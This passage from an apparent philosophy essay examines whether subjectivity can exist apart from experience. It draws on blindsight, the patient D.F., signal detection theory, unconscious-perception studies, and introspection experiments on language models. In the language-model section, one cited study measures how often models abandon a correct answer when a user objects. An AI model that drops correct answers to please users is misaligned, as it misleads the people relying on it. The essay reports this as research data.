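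One could instead treat "subjective" as a basic word and not define it by experience or anything else. The separation claim would then be neither contradictory nor trivial, but it would be very hard to assess. When people learn a basic word like "red", others can correct them by pointing to a tomato or a lime. Someone who learns "subjective" from her own case learns it from her experiences, because those are the only states she can notice from within. Nobody can inspect an unfelt visual state in that way to check whether it has the same feature. That includes D.F., since on this account the state isn't part of her experience. If two philosophers disagree about whether her state is subjective, neither can point to anything that would show the other is wrong.

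This difficulty is less serious for "experienced", because a person can usually report whether she feels something. Such reports may be wrong, but they give researchers something to test. A basic notion of subjectivity that is independent of experience, access and content has no comparable test. That doesn't make it meaningless, but a defender of the separation claim who relied on it couldn't persuade anyone who didn't already agree.

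### Whether the dispute is about words

Two people who argue about whether a tomato is a fruit can agree on all the botanical and culinary facts. To find out whether the argument about subjectivity is also only about a word, we can stop using the word and see what disagreement is left. The following table does this for some familiar cases.

| State | Can its owner know about it as nobody else can? | Does it refer to its owner without identification, and guide the whole system flexibly? | Does anyone experience it? |
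|---|---|---|---|
| A toothache | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sleeping man's intention | Yes, when he wakes up | Yes, when he wakes up | Not while he sleeps |
| The woman's unnoticed anger | Not at present | Yes | Disputed |
| D.F.'s visual state | Apparently not | To some extent | Apparently not |
| The simple robot's "door two metres ahead" | No, unless knowing is just representing | No, because it always has the same effect | Probably not |
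| A kidney's low-pressure state | No | No | Probably not |

Jonkisz and Kriegel could agree about every entry in the row for D.F.'s visual state and still disagree about whether the state is subjective. Jonkisz would say it is, because her visual system individuates it, while Kriegel would say it isn't, because it isn't present to her. If that is their only disagreement, it is about what the word "subjective" means, and they could resolve it by using a different word for each property.

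The word "experience" may cause similar trouble. *Phenomenal consciousness so-called* argues that many supposed problems about phenomenal consciousness come from obscurities in the term, and it distinguishes epistemic from non-epistemic senses of it. Block's example of a woman who suddenly notices at noon that a drill has been running all morning shows why the distinction might matter. If having an experience includes knowing about it, she began to experience the noise at noon. If it doesn't, she may have experienced it all morning, and the last column of the table is less clear than it looks.

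Jonkisz begins his 2016 paper with "the subjective or experiential aspect of consciousness", which he calls the most perplexing problem for science. He later offers individuation as a provisional account of how subjectivity developed. If "subjective" means "experiential" at the start and "directly accessible only from inside" at the end, he has answered a different question from the one readers expected. He is more careful in 2021, but a reader who saw only the headline claim that science can explain subjectivity could easily be misled.

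Other disagreements are about the cases themselves, so they remain however carefully people choose their words. Neisser and his critics disagree about whether the woman feels the anger she hasn't noticed, and Searle disagrees with anyone who thinks the man's intention itself persists while he sleeps.

It is also unclear how the columns are connected. The man can say immediately what he intends to do on Sunday, while everyone else has to ask him. Perhaps he can do this only because he is the kind of creature that has experiences. In that case the identity view would be right about something important, even if "subjective" meant "privately accessible", because no creature could have private access to its states without ever having felt anything. Or perhaps his brain keeps track of his plans and makes them available for speech, and would do so even if he had never felt anything. His zombie twin,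 if there could be one, would also say without hesitation that he was going to see his mother. The two sides would still disagree about whether the twin *knew* this in a way that nobody else could, and replacing the word "subjective" wouldn't settle that disagreement.

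## Whether anything is available only from within

It is tempting to say that the sleeping man's intention is available only from within. That could mean any of three things:

- **Exclusive possession.** Only this system can be in the state.
- **An exclusive route.** Only this system has a direct causal route to the state, so that the state affects it without an instrument or an inference in between.
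- **Exclusive knowledge.** Only this system can know the state's content.

Every object has exclusive possession of its own states. Two cars can have dents of exactly the same shape, but neither can have the other's dent. In the same way, only this woman can have her headache, and only this thermostat can be in its own cold-room state. This kind of privacy does not depend on having a mind, and measuring a state does not remove it.

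Exclusive access, where only one system is connected to a state, is less trivial but still common. The thermostat's state switches on only one boiler because its only wire leads to that boiler. An engineer could end this exclusivity by running a second wire to another device.

When people say that nobody else can know what they are thinking, they are usually claiming exclusive knowledge of their thoughts. That claim could be proved wrong with a good enough measuring instrument, because someone could use it to learn a state's content without being in the state or having a direct route to it.

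Arguments for privacy often move from one of these claims to another. Georgiev (2020), in *Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information*, argues that nobody can observe anyone else's experiences. He points out that looking at a brain doesn't make us experience what that brain is experiencing, but this concerns possession, not knowledge. He also imagines someone deaf from birth who uses an advanced scanner to watch the brain of a person at a concert. She could work out that the listener was hearing instruments, but she couldn't imagine what hearing them was like. This example does concern knowledge, but the deaf woman, like Mary before she saw red, lacks something that many people have. Her case therefore doesn't show that only the listener can know what hearing the instruments was like.

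### Three switches

A hypothetical example shows how exclusive knowledge depends on measurement. A robot contains three switches, A, B and C. Each is equally likely to be up or down, whatever the positions of the other two, so the robot has eight equally likely internal states, and specifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The robot turns left if A is up and right if A is down. B and C affect how it processes signals from its sensors, but not which way it turns.

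An onlooker who sees the robot turn left learns that A is up, which is one bit. Four states are still possible, so she needs log₂ 4 = 2 more bits to pick out the right one. Those two bits are available only inside the robot. If she attaches a probe that reads B, one bit remains hidden, and if she also reads C, none does.

| What the onlooker can use | States still possible | Bits available only inside |
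|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 3 |
| The robot's turn | 4 | 2 |
| The turn and a probe on B | 2 | 1 |
| The turn and probes on B and C | 1 | 0 |

In the notation of information theory, the hidden information is H(S | O), the uncertainty about the state S that remains for someone who knows the observations O. It equals the total uncertainty minus what the observations reveal, so after the onlooker watches the robot turn, 3 − 1 = 2 bits remain hidden. A probe on A would reveal nothing new, because she has already seen which way the robot turned. B and C might affect the robot's later behaviour, in which case she could learn their positions by watching for longer, without a probe.

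The robot is the same in every row of the table and only the onlooker's means change, so this kind of privacy is a relation between a state and an observer. If subjectivity were this kind of privacy, an engineer could make the robot's states less subjective by using better equipment. The same state could also be subjective relative to a child watching the robot but not relative to the engineer.

Someone might therefore look for information that no possible instrument could reveal. Georgiev accepts that people can read and copy ordinary information, such as a film on a DVD, as often as they like. He concludes that consciousness consists of quantum information, because no measurement can reveal the complete quantum state of a single system. Holevo's theorem limits how many ordinary bits anyone can extract from such a system.

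But this limit would also apply to the rest of the person's brain if it had to learn about the state by interacting with it. Georgiev could reply that a conscious mind doesn't measure its quantum state, because it *is* that state. That reply again relies on exclusive possession, and an electron possesses its quantum state in the same way. So even if he is right that some physical states are permanently hidden, that doesn't explain why any of them would be subjective.

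### Blood pressure and body position

When blood pressure rises, receptors in the walls of the large arteries stretch and send signals to the brainstem, which slows the heart and widens the blood vessels until the pressure falls. People don't feel this happening. A woman has exclusive possession of her brainstem's state, and she has an exclusive route because her receptors' nerves lead to nobody else's brain. But a nurse with an inflatable cuff can measure her blood pressure in a minute, and the woman can't say what it is until she looks at the display.

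As with the kidney, the information is available within the woman's body but not to *her*, so whether it counts as available "from within" depends on which of these the phrase means.

She doesn't gain private access by reading the display, either. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can then say correctly whether he has a fever, but anyone in the room could have learned this in the same way.

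Body position is different, because people can usually report it without an instrument. A woman who closes her eyes and raises her left arm knows that it is raised. An onlooker can see this too, so she isn't the only one who can know it, but she can tell through the nerves from her muscles and joints, and the onlooker can't.

Her route isn't always more reliable than the onlooker's. If someone vibrates the tendon of a muscle in her arm, she may feel the arm moving while it is still. The onlooker then knows where the arm is better than she does. She may still know better where her arm *seems* to be, but that is a fact about her experience, not her arm.

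Body position is also a problem for Farkas's definition of the mind, because the position of the woman's arm seems to satisfy the definition but isn't part of her mind. Farkas could answer that a surgeon might one day connect the woman's nerves to someone else's brain, so that the other person could know about the arm in the same way. But then Farkas would have to explain why a surgeon couldn't do the same for the woman's thoughts.

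Having exclusive direct access to a signal doesn't determine whether a person feels anything. Signals from a person's muscles and joints help her say where her arm is, and they also help her keep her balance, mostly without her noticing. Nobody else has direct access to these signals in either case.

### Reading a brain

In some experiments, researchers learn something about a person's brain state that she doesn't know herself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes a technique called decoded neurofeedback. A woman looks at pictures of faces while a scanner records her brain activity. She also sees a circle, and the experimenters tell her to make it as large as possible without telling her what controls its size. A computer program, already trained to predict from brain activity how much people like a face, converts her activity into a score. The circle grows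 as the score rises.

Through trial and error, people can learn to produce the activity that enlarges the circle. The experimenters may then test whether the woman finds previously neutral faces more attractive. During the training, the experimenters know they are rewarding activity that goes with liking a face. The woman is learning to change activity in her own brain, but all she knows is that the circle is growing.

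Such a decoder is far from a complete probe, since it reduces a great deal of brain activity to a single number. It also depends on first-person reports, because researchers trained it on people's ratings of faces. That dependence doesn't guarantee that people will always know more about their preferences than a decoder can reveal. Early thermometer makers had to start from sensations of warmth and cold, but people now trust a thermometer over a chilled hand. Researchers can't collect ratings of how unfelt states feel, so they have to relate brain activity to what they show a person or to what she does.

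One objection is that even a perfect decoder would leave out what it is like for the woman to like a face. If the state's content is only what it represents, a complete decoder would leave none of that content for her alone to know, but if content includes how the state feels, perhaps nobody else could know all of it. This objection doesn't support the separation claim, though, because an unfelt state doesn't feel like anything. If a complete probe revealed what such a state represents and does, its owner would have nothing left that only she could know.

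### Two people and one sensation

A person's exclusive access to their own mental states depends on where the nerves happen to run. *Mindmelding* describes a thought experiment in which the fibres leaving one person's temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, branch and also connect to matching places in another person's brain. If the connections worked, the second person could experience the first person's conscious representations.

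Something like this may already have happened to Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins whose heads are joined and whose brains are connected by a bridge of tissue. Their family reports that each senses some of what the other sees and feels. *Fetal MRI findings in conjoined twin pregnancies* cites a review that found fused brain tissue in only about 30 per cent of pairs with joined heads. The evidence about the Hogans comes mostly from people who know them, and one twin might sometimes be responding to her sister's movements. But the connection between their brains makes the reports more believable than they would be about two people with separate brains.

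Suppose someone touches Krista's hand and Tatiana feels it. Perhaps the twins share a single sensation, or perhaps each has her own and the two sensations merely have the same cause, as when two people hear the same bell. In the second case, each twin's sensation is still hers alone. *When Two Become One* also discusses "mind mergers", in which originally separate minds combine into one. If the twins' minds had merged to that extent, there would be only one subject to have the sensation. The reports don't settle which description is correct.

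On any of them, the touch is felt. It would be strange to say that Krista's sensation stopped being subjective because Tatiana also had direct access to it. This suggests that the word "only" matters less to the definition of private access than it first appears to. A state can be directly available from within a system even if a second system has the same kind of access. The direct access is then what matters for subjectivity, and whether anyone else has it is a separate fact about how the two systems are connected.

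### Testing language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are useful for studying private access because researchers can control what an outsider knows about them. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to choose its next word. An engineer with a copy of the model can read every activation, so a complete probe already exists, but the experiments compare the model with an outsider with more limited means.

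Researchers compare the model with different outside observers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) compares it with someone who can analyse only its behaviour. Song and colleagues allow the observer any method that uses no more computation than the model's own. A model could therefore meet one standard for private access but not the other.

The usual design comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained two models on the same record of how one of them behaved, then had both predict that model's behaviour in new cases, such as what the second character of its answer would be. Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's. The researchers couldn't repeat this success on more complex tasks, such as those with long answers.

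Later results have been mixed. Song and colleagues tested whether models could report their own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models that saw the same sentences.

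A model might also predict its own behaviour better than other models can just because they differ from it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this with 21 models, some of them near duplicates that differed only in their random starting values. They compared each model's answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. After accounting for similarity between models, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

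Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model had an advantage over another model in answering questions about its own internal workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's output would change if some of its activations were replaced. Qwen's answers were exactly right 64.0 per cent of the time and Llama's 54.1 per cent. When the models had to predict how removing a hint from a question would change Qwen's output, the figures were 83.4 and 58.1 per cent.

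Similarity between models may explain some of this too. In another of their tests, models described what individual features of Llama-3.1-8B's activations responded to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70.3, but an earlier version of Llama scored 77.0. The earlier Llama had no access to the newer one's workings except what the researchers gave it, so it probably did well because it was built and trained in a similar way.

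Two studies of how models describe their own behaviour also give conflicting evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different patient. The explanations produced 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement in these predictions. They helped more than explanations from outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside models were stronger.

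Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, instead asked twelve models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with their behaviour (r = 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A model's behaviour correlated about as well with its predictions about AI agents in general (0.28), and better with other models' predictions about *themselves* (0.35). The models seem to have relied on a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Both studies can be right, since explaining an answer one has just given is a different task from predicting how often one will do something.

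In other experiments, researchers look at the activations directly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On factual questions that one model got right and another got wrong, a classifier that read the model's own activations did about 5 per cent better than one that read the other model's. On mathematical questions it had no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues call the extra information private, but they could read it with their own probe, so, like the state of the robot's switches, it was hidden only from some observers.

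Being able to read a state doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI predictor three tools that turn activations into descriptions, and asked it to judge whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than reading the conversation alone. Nothing was hidden from the tools in principle, but their descriptions rarely contained causal claims.

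Aoki and colleagues adapted neurofeedback to test whether a model can control its activations. The model had to repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score that the researchers calculated from its activations. Since the sentence never changed, the model couldn't succeed by writing something more cheerful or more moral. Across four models and three sets of sentences, any effects were small and inconsistent.

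### Why a positive result wouldn't show experience

Even if every experiment had found that models predict themselves better than outsiders do, this would show only that they have private access relative to those outsiders. Two proposed explanations for such an advantage don't mention anything the model feels. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could predict the second character of its answer by working out the answer internally and then picking out that character. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and denies that it demonstrates explicit awareness of how the model processes information.

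A much simpler system could also pass such a test. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain measurement of the activations exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably with no self-monitoring beyond a direct causal link. Similarly, we could give the robot a screen that shows whether switch B is up. An onlooker who sees only which way the robot turns would guess B's position correctly half the time, while the screen would always be right. This large advantage gives us no reason to think that the robot feels the position of its switch.

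Singh and colleagues think introspection in the strong sense also requires a second-order representation, one about another of the system's representations. Someone who accepts Kriegel's theory might take the right kind of self-representation as evidence of experience, but that inference would depend on the theory. We can't tell from the model's accuracy alone whether its self-representation makes anything present to it. A negative result would be equally inconclusive, since a dog couldn't answer questions about what it would do tomorrow, yet most people believe it can feel pain.

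In this sense of "subjective", a model with private access would be an example of the separation claim only if it had no experiences, and the experiments can't establish that either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) calculates how probable it is that current language models are capable of consciousness, using different assumptions about what consciousness depends on and how to read the evidence. The results ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, and the paper warns that this shows how much the assumptions matter and is not a measured range. The robot with three switches is a safer example, because hardly anyone would think it feels anything. But its access is private only because its switches affect it directly and the onlooker hasn't yet attached a probe.

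## What research on unconscious processing shows

Unlike the robot with three switches, people feel a great deal, so a human example of the separation claim needs evidence that a person did not feel one particular state. Researchers usually look for this evidence by asking the person.

Suppose an experimenter flashes a faint line on a screen and a woman says she saw nothing. She may have had no experience of the line, or she may have had a faint one but not been confident enough to mention it, or noticed a flicker that she didn't think counted as seeing a line. She would give the same answer in each case, but only in the first would her visual system have registered the line without her feeling anything. Even then, we would still need to explain in what sense that visual state was subjective.

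### Cautious answers

Signal detection theory separates what a person can detect from what she is willing to report. In a simple example, each flash produces some amount of activity in the woman's visual system. The amount varies around 0 when there is no line and around 2 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2. Her criterion is the amount of activity above which she says yes. A neutral criterion lies halfway between the averages, at 1.

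| Task | Lines she reports or finds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| "Was there a line?", with a neutral criterion of 1 | 84% | 16% |
| "Was there a line?", with a cautious criterion of 3 | 16% | 0.1% |
| "Which of these two flashes contained the line?" | 92% | Not applicable |

She denies seeing about five lines out of six with the cautious criterion. When she has to choose between two flashes, she can just pick the one that produced more activity, and she is right 92 per cent of the time. Someone who compared only the last two rows might think they had discovered an unconscious ability, but her visual system works equally well in all three.

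In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, an exchange between Ian Phillips and Block, Phillips suggests that people might be cautious about reporting what they see because they lack confidence, are in a low mood or have ideas about what the experimenter wants. A person who has lost part of her sight may also keep using a criterion that suited her before the injury.

People with normal sight can also be cautious about reporting what they see. In inattentional blindness, someone concentrating on one thing fails to report another in plain view. Nartker et al. (2024) found that such observers are biased towards saying they noticed nothing, although they remain sensitive to the things they deny noticing. This fits the hypothesis that they were aware of these things to some degree.

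A cautious criterion for reporting can explain why an experience would go unreported, but it doesn't show whether there was one. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, accept that "not seen" may only mean "not seen as well as the others", but warn that a fixation on avoiding criterion effects can also mislead researchers.

### Whether GY sees

GY, the most thoroughly studied blindsight patient, had a traffic accident at age eight that destroyed nearly all the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain. He says he lost all his vision to the right. Yet in some experiments he can almost always tell which way something on his right is moving.

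Most researchers think GY does this without any visual experience. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that GY has very poor and unusual conscious vision but is too cautious to report it. Part of Phillips's evidence comes from Azzopardi and Cowey, who measured GY's criterion in 1998. It was about two standard deviations above neutral when they asked him whether a stimulus had appeared, as in the second row of the table, but roughly neutral when he had to choose between two intervals.

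If GY reports little because he is cautious, he should report more when the question changes. In 2001, Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at different places in his blind field. He hardly ever pressed a button when told to press it if he *saw* something, but he pressed it for large parts of the field when told to press it if he was *aware* of something. In another experiment, GY knew where a black disc might appear and had to say in which of two intervals it appeared. At two of the locations he was right on 98 and 97 per cent of trials and reported awareness on 65 and 62 per cent, and he said he was "seeing a lot".

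Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, agree that GY is sometimes aware of something. They doubt that this awareness explains what he can do, because being aware only that something happened wouldn't let him tell whether a line was horizontal or vertical. They suggest that he may have learned to recognise some bodily effect of the stimulus, such as a movement of his eyes, and so know that something had appeared without consciously knowing what it was.

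The separation claim would hold even if GY felt that something had happened in his blind field, as long as the state that registered the line's orientation was unfelt.

Michel and Lau's strongest evidence is a 2011 study by Persaud and colleagues. Persaud's team showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet on his answers on both sides, so he wasn't generally more timid about the blind side. But his bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well on the blind side.

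Phillips replies that equal performance doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can use a traffic light's position to tell that it means stop, and someone who can't recognise shapes can use its colour, but the light looks different to each of them. GY's experiences on the blind side may be so unlike ordinary sight that he hesitates to call them seeing. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc. Small changes to a stimulus within the blind field, such as in its contrast or location, can also alter how often GY reports awareness without a matching change in his performance. They don't see why each of these changes should make his experience less visual.

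The two sides also disagree about what a criterion is. Phillips thinks it is a threshold for responding and that GY experiences signals even when they fall below it. Michel and Lau think there is also a perceptual criterion, below which activity in the visual system produces no experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people don't faintly hallucinate elephants as a result. If GY's perceptual criterion is unusually high, a signal could be strong enough to guide his choices and still not be felt.

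There is some independent evidence that a change in criterion can be a change in perception. When two beeps accompany a single flash, people often see two flashes, and signal detection analysis measures this illusion partly as a shift in criterion. Researchers have also shifted the criterion of mice by altering activity in the visual cortex, with little effect on their sensitivity. But these findings don't show whether GY's unusual criterion is a matter of what he perceives or how he responds. The effect of replacing "see" with "aware" in his instructions looks more like a change in how he responds, as Phillips says, because the stimulus stayed the same. Michel and Lau can answer that he was reporting a different kind of awareness rather than lowering his standard for the same kind.

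GY's results with stationary stimuli don't settle the matter either. In theory, a person should be √2 times as sensitive when choosing between two intervals as when answering yes or no. For stationary stimuli, though not for moving ones, GY's ratio is higher, so he seems to have information that he can use to choose between intervals but not to detect a stimulus. Phillips adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's explanation that GY's criterion varies from trial to trial. If the criterion of the woman in the example varied with a standard deviation of 1, her d′ of 2 would appear to be about 1.4 (2/√2) in the yes-or-no task but would stay the same in the choice task. Michel and Lau accept that the criterion may vary, but suggest it does so *because* GY has no experience of the stimulus to anchor it.

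Researchers have redescribed the vision of another patient, GR, as well as GY's. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) asked whether GR had unconscious vision or severely degraded conscious vision, and they favoured the second description.

Michel and Lau think researchers who compare conscious with unconscious perception should hold the strength of the visual signal fixed, since blindsight shows that strength and consciousness can vary separately. Schwitzgebel objects in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026) that even if they are right about blindsight, a strong signal might be a large part of what ordinary visual consciousness consists in. Height and bone length can also vary separately, because the tissue between people's bones compresses during the day and leaves them a centimetre or two shorter at night, but taller people still mostly have longer bones. The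 separation claim needs only one exception, so this objection doesn't count against it.

If GY's visual state is unfelt, it is a reasonable candidate for perspectival content, because it registers where something is in relation to his gaze. It also guides his deliberate choices. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to say where a striped patch had *not* appeared. When high-contrast patches were shown on his blind side, he wrongly chose the patch's location on 62 per cent of trials. When asked where the patch had appeared, he chose correctly on 64 per cent. Because he couldn't use the information to do the opposite of what it prompted, they concluded that it was unconscious. Phillips suggests that GY followed a rule of picking the stronger signal unless he definitely saw the patch, which he rarely thought he did. On either account, he uses the state much less flexibly than people use ordinary sight.

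### Two weak measurements

Many experiments avoid the criterion problem by requiring people to guess. If people can't guess better than chance which picture they were shown, but the picture still affects their brain activity or how fast they respond, researchers conclude that they processed it unconsciously.

Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, describe a statistical mistake in this reasoning. Suppose people guess whether a hidden picture showed a face or a house and are right 52 per cent of the time, and a computer reading their brain scans is also right 52 per cent of the time. A short guessing test may be too small to distinguish 52 per cent from chance, while a larger set of scans can be enough. Researchers would then report that the brain had information the people lacked, although the two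 measures were equally accurate. To show that the brain measure is better, they have to compare the two directly.

Streicher and colleagues did this for 80 experimental conditions from 16 brain-imaging studies. Only eight showed an advantage for brain activity over guessing, even though they had chosen the most promising results from each study and made assumptions that favoured an advantage. But they lacked the full data for most of the studies and had to use one experiment to estimate how much individuals vary. They also left out studies of patients, so their results don't bear directly on GY or D.F.

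In the other 72 conditions, brain activity carried no more information than people's guesses did. This doesn't show that people experienced the pictures, because guesses may themselves draw on unconscious information. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy argue that they do in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (2024). In their experiment, a briefly visible stimulus could speed up the response to the next one. A consciously perceived stimulus had this effect whether people responded quickly or slowly, but a stimulus they rated invisible had it only when they responded quickly. Micher and colleagues conclude that the "invisible" trials didn't just involve a faint experience, since a faint experience should have produced the conscious pattern.

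The result gives some reason to trust people who say they saw nothing, though a sceptic could reply that a faint experience might have a weaker effect that fades sooner. The result also means that a guessing test can be too strict, because researchers who accept only cases where people guess at chance may discard the unconscious processing they are looking for. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* examines a similar risk in experiments that try to remove every bias from people's reports.

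When the evidence is this uncertain, conclusions depend heavily on the starting assumption. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, thinks researchers should assume that all perception is conscious until they are forced to abandon that view, because it requires fewer assumptions. Everyone already accepts conscious signals and variable criteria, and unconscious perception would add a second kind of signal. Block points out that there is no scientific proof that any given state is *conscious* either, including a reader's present experience of a page, so the standard should be good reasons rather than proof. Publication bias may also play a part, since *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention'* notes that a claim to have found unconscious processing is more appealing to publish than a claim that there was none.

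### D.F. and vision for action

D.F., whose brain damage came from carbon monoxide poisoning, differs from GY in that a cautious criterion doesn't easily explain her case. When Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described the card-posting task in 1991, they also reported that she did badly if she had to turn the card to match the slot without posting it. Matching didn't require a yes-or-no answer, so if she had only been reluctant to admit what she saw, she could have turned the card correctly in both tasks.

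Goodale and Milner explain the difference by dividing vision into two streams, one through the lower part of the brain that supports recognition and conscious sight, and one through the upper part that guides movement. D.F.'s damage is mainly to the lower stream. The upper stream has to represent things egocentrically, meaning in relation to the body, because the brain can't guide a hand to a cup without registering where the cup is relative to the hand. If Goodale and Milner are right, D.F. is an unusually clear example of perspectival content without experience.

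Thomas Schenk proposed another description in 2006. He found that D.F. did well when a task depended on where something was in relation to her and badly when it depended on how objects were placed in relation to one another, whether the task required a movement or a judgement. Schenk's description supports the claim that her remaining vision is egocentric but weakens the claim that it is unconscious. If she can make judgements about egocentric position, she can use that information for more than guiding her hand, and she might experience some of it.

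The posting task also doesn't rule out that D.F. briefly experiences the slot's angle in a form she can use only to move. Nothing she says supports this, but the matching task shows only that the information isn't available for matching, and Block distinguishes access from experience. Someone who thinks experience can occur without access can't use the matching task alone to show that D.F.'s state is unfelt.

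### The person or her visual system

Even if D.F.'s state is unfelt, it may not belong to her as an individual. Phillips makes this argument against Block, using a standard from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who believes in unconscious perception. Burge counts a state as a perception only if it represents how things are in the world and belongs to the individual, not just to a system within her, such as the one that controls her movements. The clearest sign that a state belongs to the individual is that she can use its content in deciding what to do.

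An experiment by Norman, Akins and Kentridge (2014) shows why Phillips thinks the second condition is hard to meet. They flashed a coloured patch that nobody could detect, changed the lighting, and then asked people to name the colour of a second patch. Because the lighting had changed, the two patches could match in surface colour, which a red apple keeps in both sun and shade, or in the light they sent to the eye, but not in both. People answered about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched. Their visual systems had evidently corrected for the lighting and represented the colour of the surface.

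Phillips accepts that this is probably an unconscious representation of something in the world. But he thinks the hidden patch merely prepared the visual system to process the same colour again. The person couldn't use the first colour to decide anything so, as with the kidney's low-pressure state, there is no reason to attribute the representation to her.

Block answers with an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2006). They showed one eye two pictures side by side, one of a nude and one scrambled. Rapidly changing coloured patterns shown to the other eye kept people from seeing either picture, a technique called continuous flash suppression. The researchers then briefly showed tilted stripes on one side and asked which way they leaned. People judge this more accurately where they are already attending, so their accuracy showed whether the hidden nude had attracted or repelled their attention.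 Heterosexual men's attention usually moved away from nude men, while heterosexual women's and gay men's attention tended to be drawn to nudes of either sex or unaffected by them. Jiang and colleagues excluded anyone who noticed a difference between the two sides.

Block argues that a response which reflects someone's sexual preferences reflects her values, and so belongs to her and not just to her visual system. Phillips replies that sexual preferences also affect pupil size, and a change in pupil size is hardly something a person does. A reflex can follow a person's preferences without being guided by them on each occasion. Block says this view of pupils is out of date, because attention and imagery affect them as well.

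That may be so, but a process can be sensitive to attention without belonging to the person, just as digestion is sensitive to worry. Phillips suggests that researchers would have to vary a preference from trial to trial and see whether the response varies with it. That is a better test, but Jiang and colleagues couldn't carry it out with sexual preferences.

Block notices that the two requirements conflict. The best evidence that someone saw a picture unconsciously would be that it had no effect on her, but then she wouldn't have perceived it at all. The more effect a state has on her, the easier it is to suspect that she experienced it. The separation claim faces the same conflict if a subjective state has to be available to the whole organism. Norman and colleagues have good evidence that a state is unfelt but little evidence that it is the person's own. GY chooses deliberately, which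 strengthens the case that his state is his own, but Phillips thinks he is conscious of it for the same reason.

Someone who thinks perspectival content is enough for subjectivity can reject this standard and count states that belong only to the visual system as subjective, but she would then have to count the robot's entry too.

### Putting objects together

Block's other evidence that unconscious states can belong to a person concerns understanding. To notice that a basketball player is holding a watermelon, one has to recognise the player and the watermelon and know that they don't go together, which takes more than detecting edges and colours.

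Mudrik and colleagues reported in 2011 that people can notice without awareness when an object doesn't fit its scene. They hid photographs with continuous flash suppression and slowly made them easier to see. Some photographs were ordinary, such as one of a basketball game, and others had something odd in them, such as a watermelon in place of the ball. People pressed a key as soon as any part of a scene appeared. They responded sooner to the odd scenes, which suggested that they had registered the oddity before they saw anything. When the researchers instead blended the photographs into the flashing patterns used to hide them, so that people saw the photographs consciously from the start, people responded no sooner to the odd scenes.

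In 2013, Mudrik and Christof Koch found a similar effect with a different technique. They showed people a scene for 33 milliseconds between two patterns that hid it, then a visible scene to judge as normal or weird. People who said they had seen nothing of the hidden scene were slower to call the visible scene normal if the hidden one had been weird.

In a 2014 review, Mudrik, Nathan Faivre and Koch used such findings to examine when people can combine information without awareness. Jonkisz relied on the review for his claim that even integrated information can be unconscious, and took from it four circumstances in which this might happen: the information is close together in space and time, its meaning is fairly simple, it comes through a single sense, or it isn't new to the person. A familiar pair of letters flashed side by side would be a better candidate than a joke in an unfamiliar film.

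The evidence from odd scenes has since largely collapsed. Stein and colleagues had already criticised this type of experiment in 2011, pointing out that people couldn't predict when a picture would appear in the hidden condition, whereas in the visible condition it appeared at a fairly regular time. When they mixed the two kinds of trial, pictures that emerged from suppression sooner were also easier to detect without suppression. Their pictures were faces. Block conceded that the usual controls were inadequate, but he still defended the study of odd scenes because Mudrik and colleagues had matched their photographs for simple features such as colour.

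This defence matters less if the effect doesn't exist. Pieter Moors and colleagues repeated the 2011 experiment in 2016 and found no conclusive evidence that people process the oddity of a hidden scene. In 2018, Natalie Biderman and Mudrik failed to reproduce the 2013 result, and their data favoured the hypothesis of no unconscious effect. They did find that people took longer to process odd scenes when they saw them consciously, even if they didn't explicitly notice the oddity.

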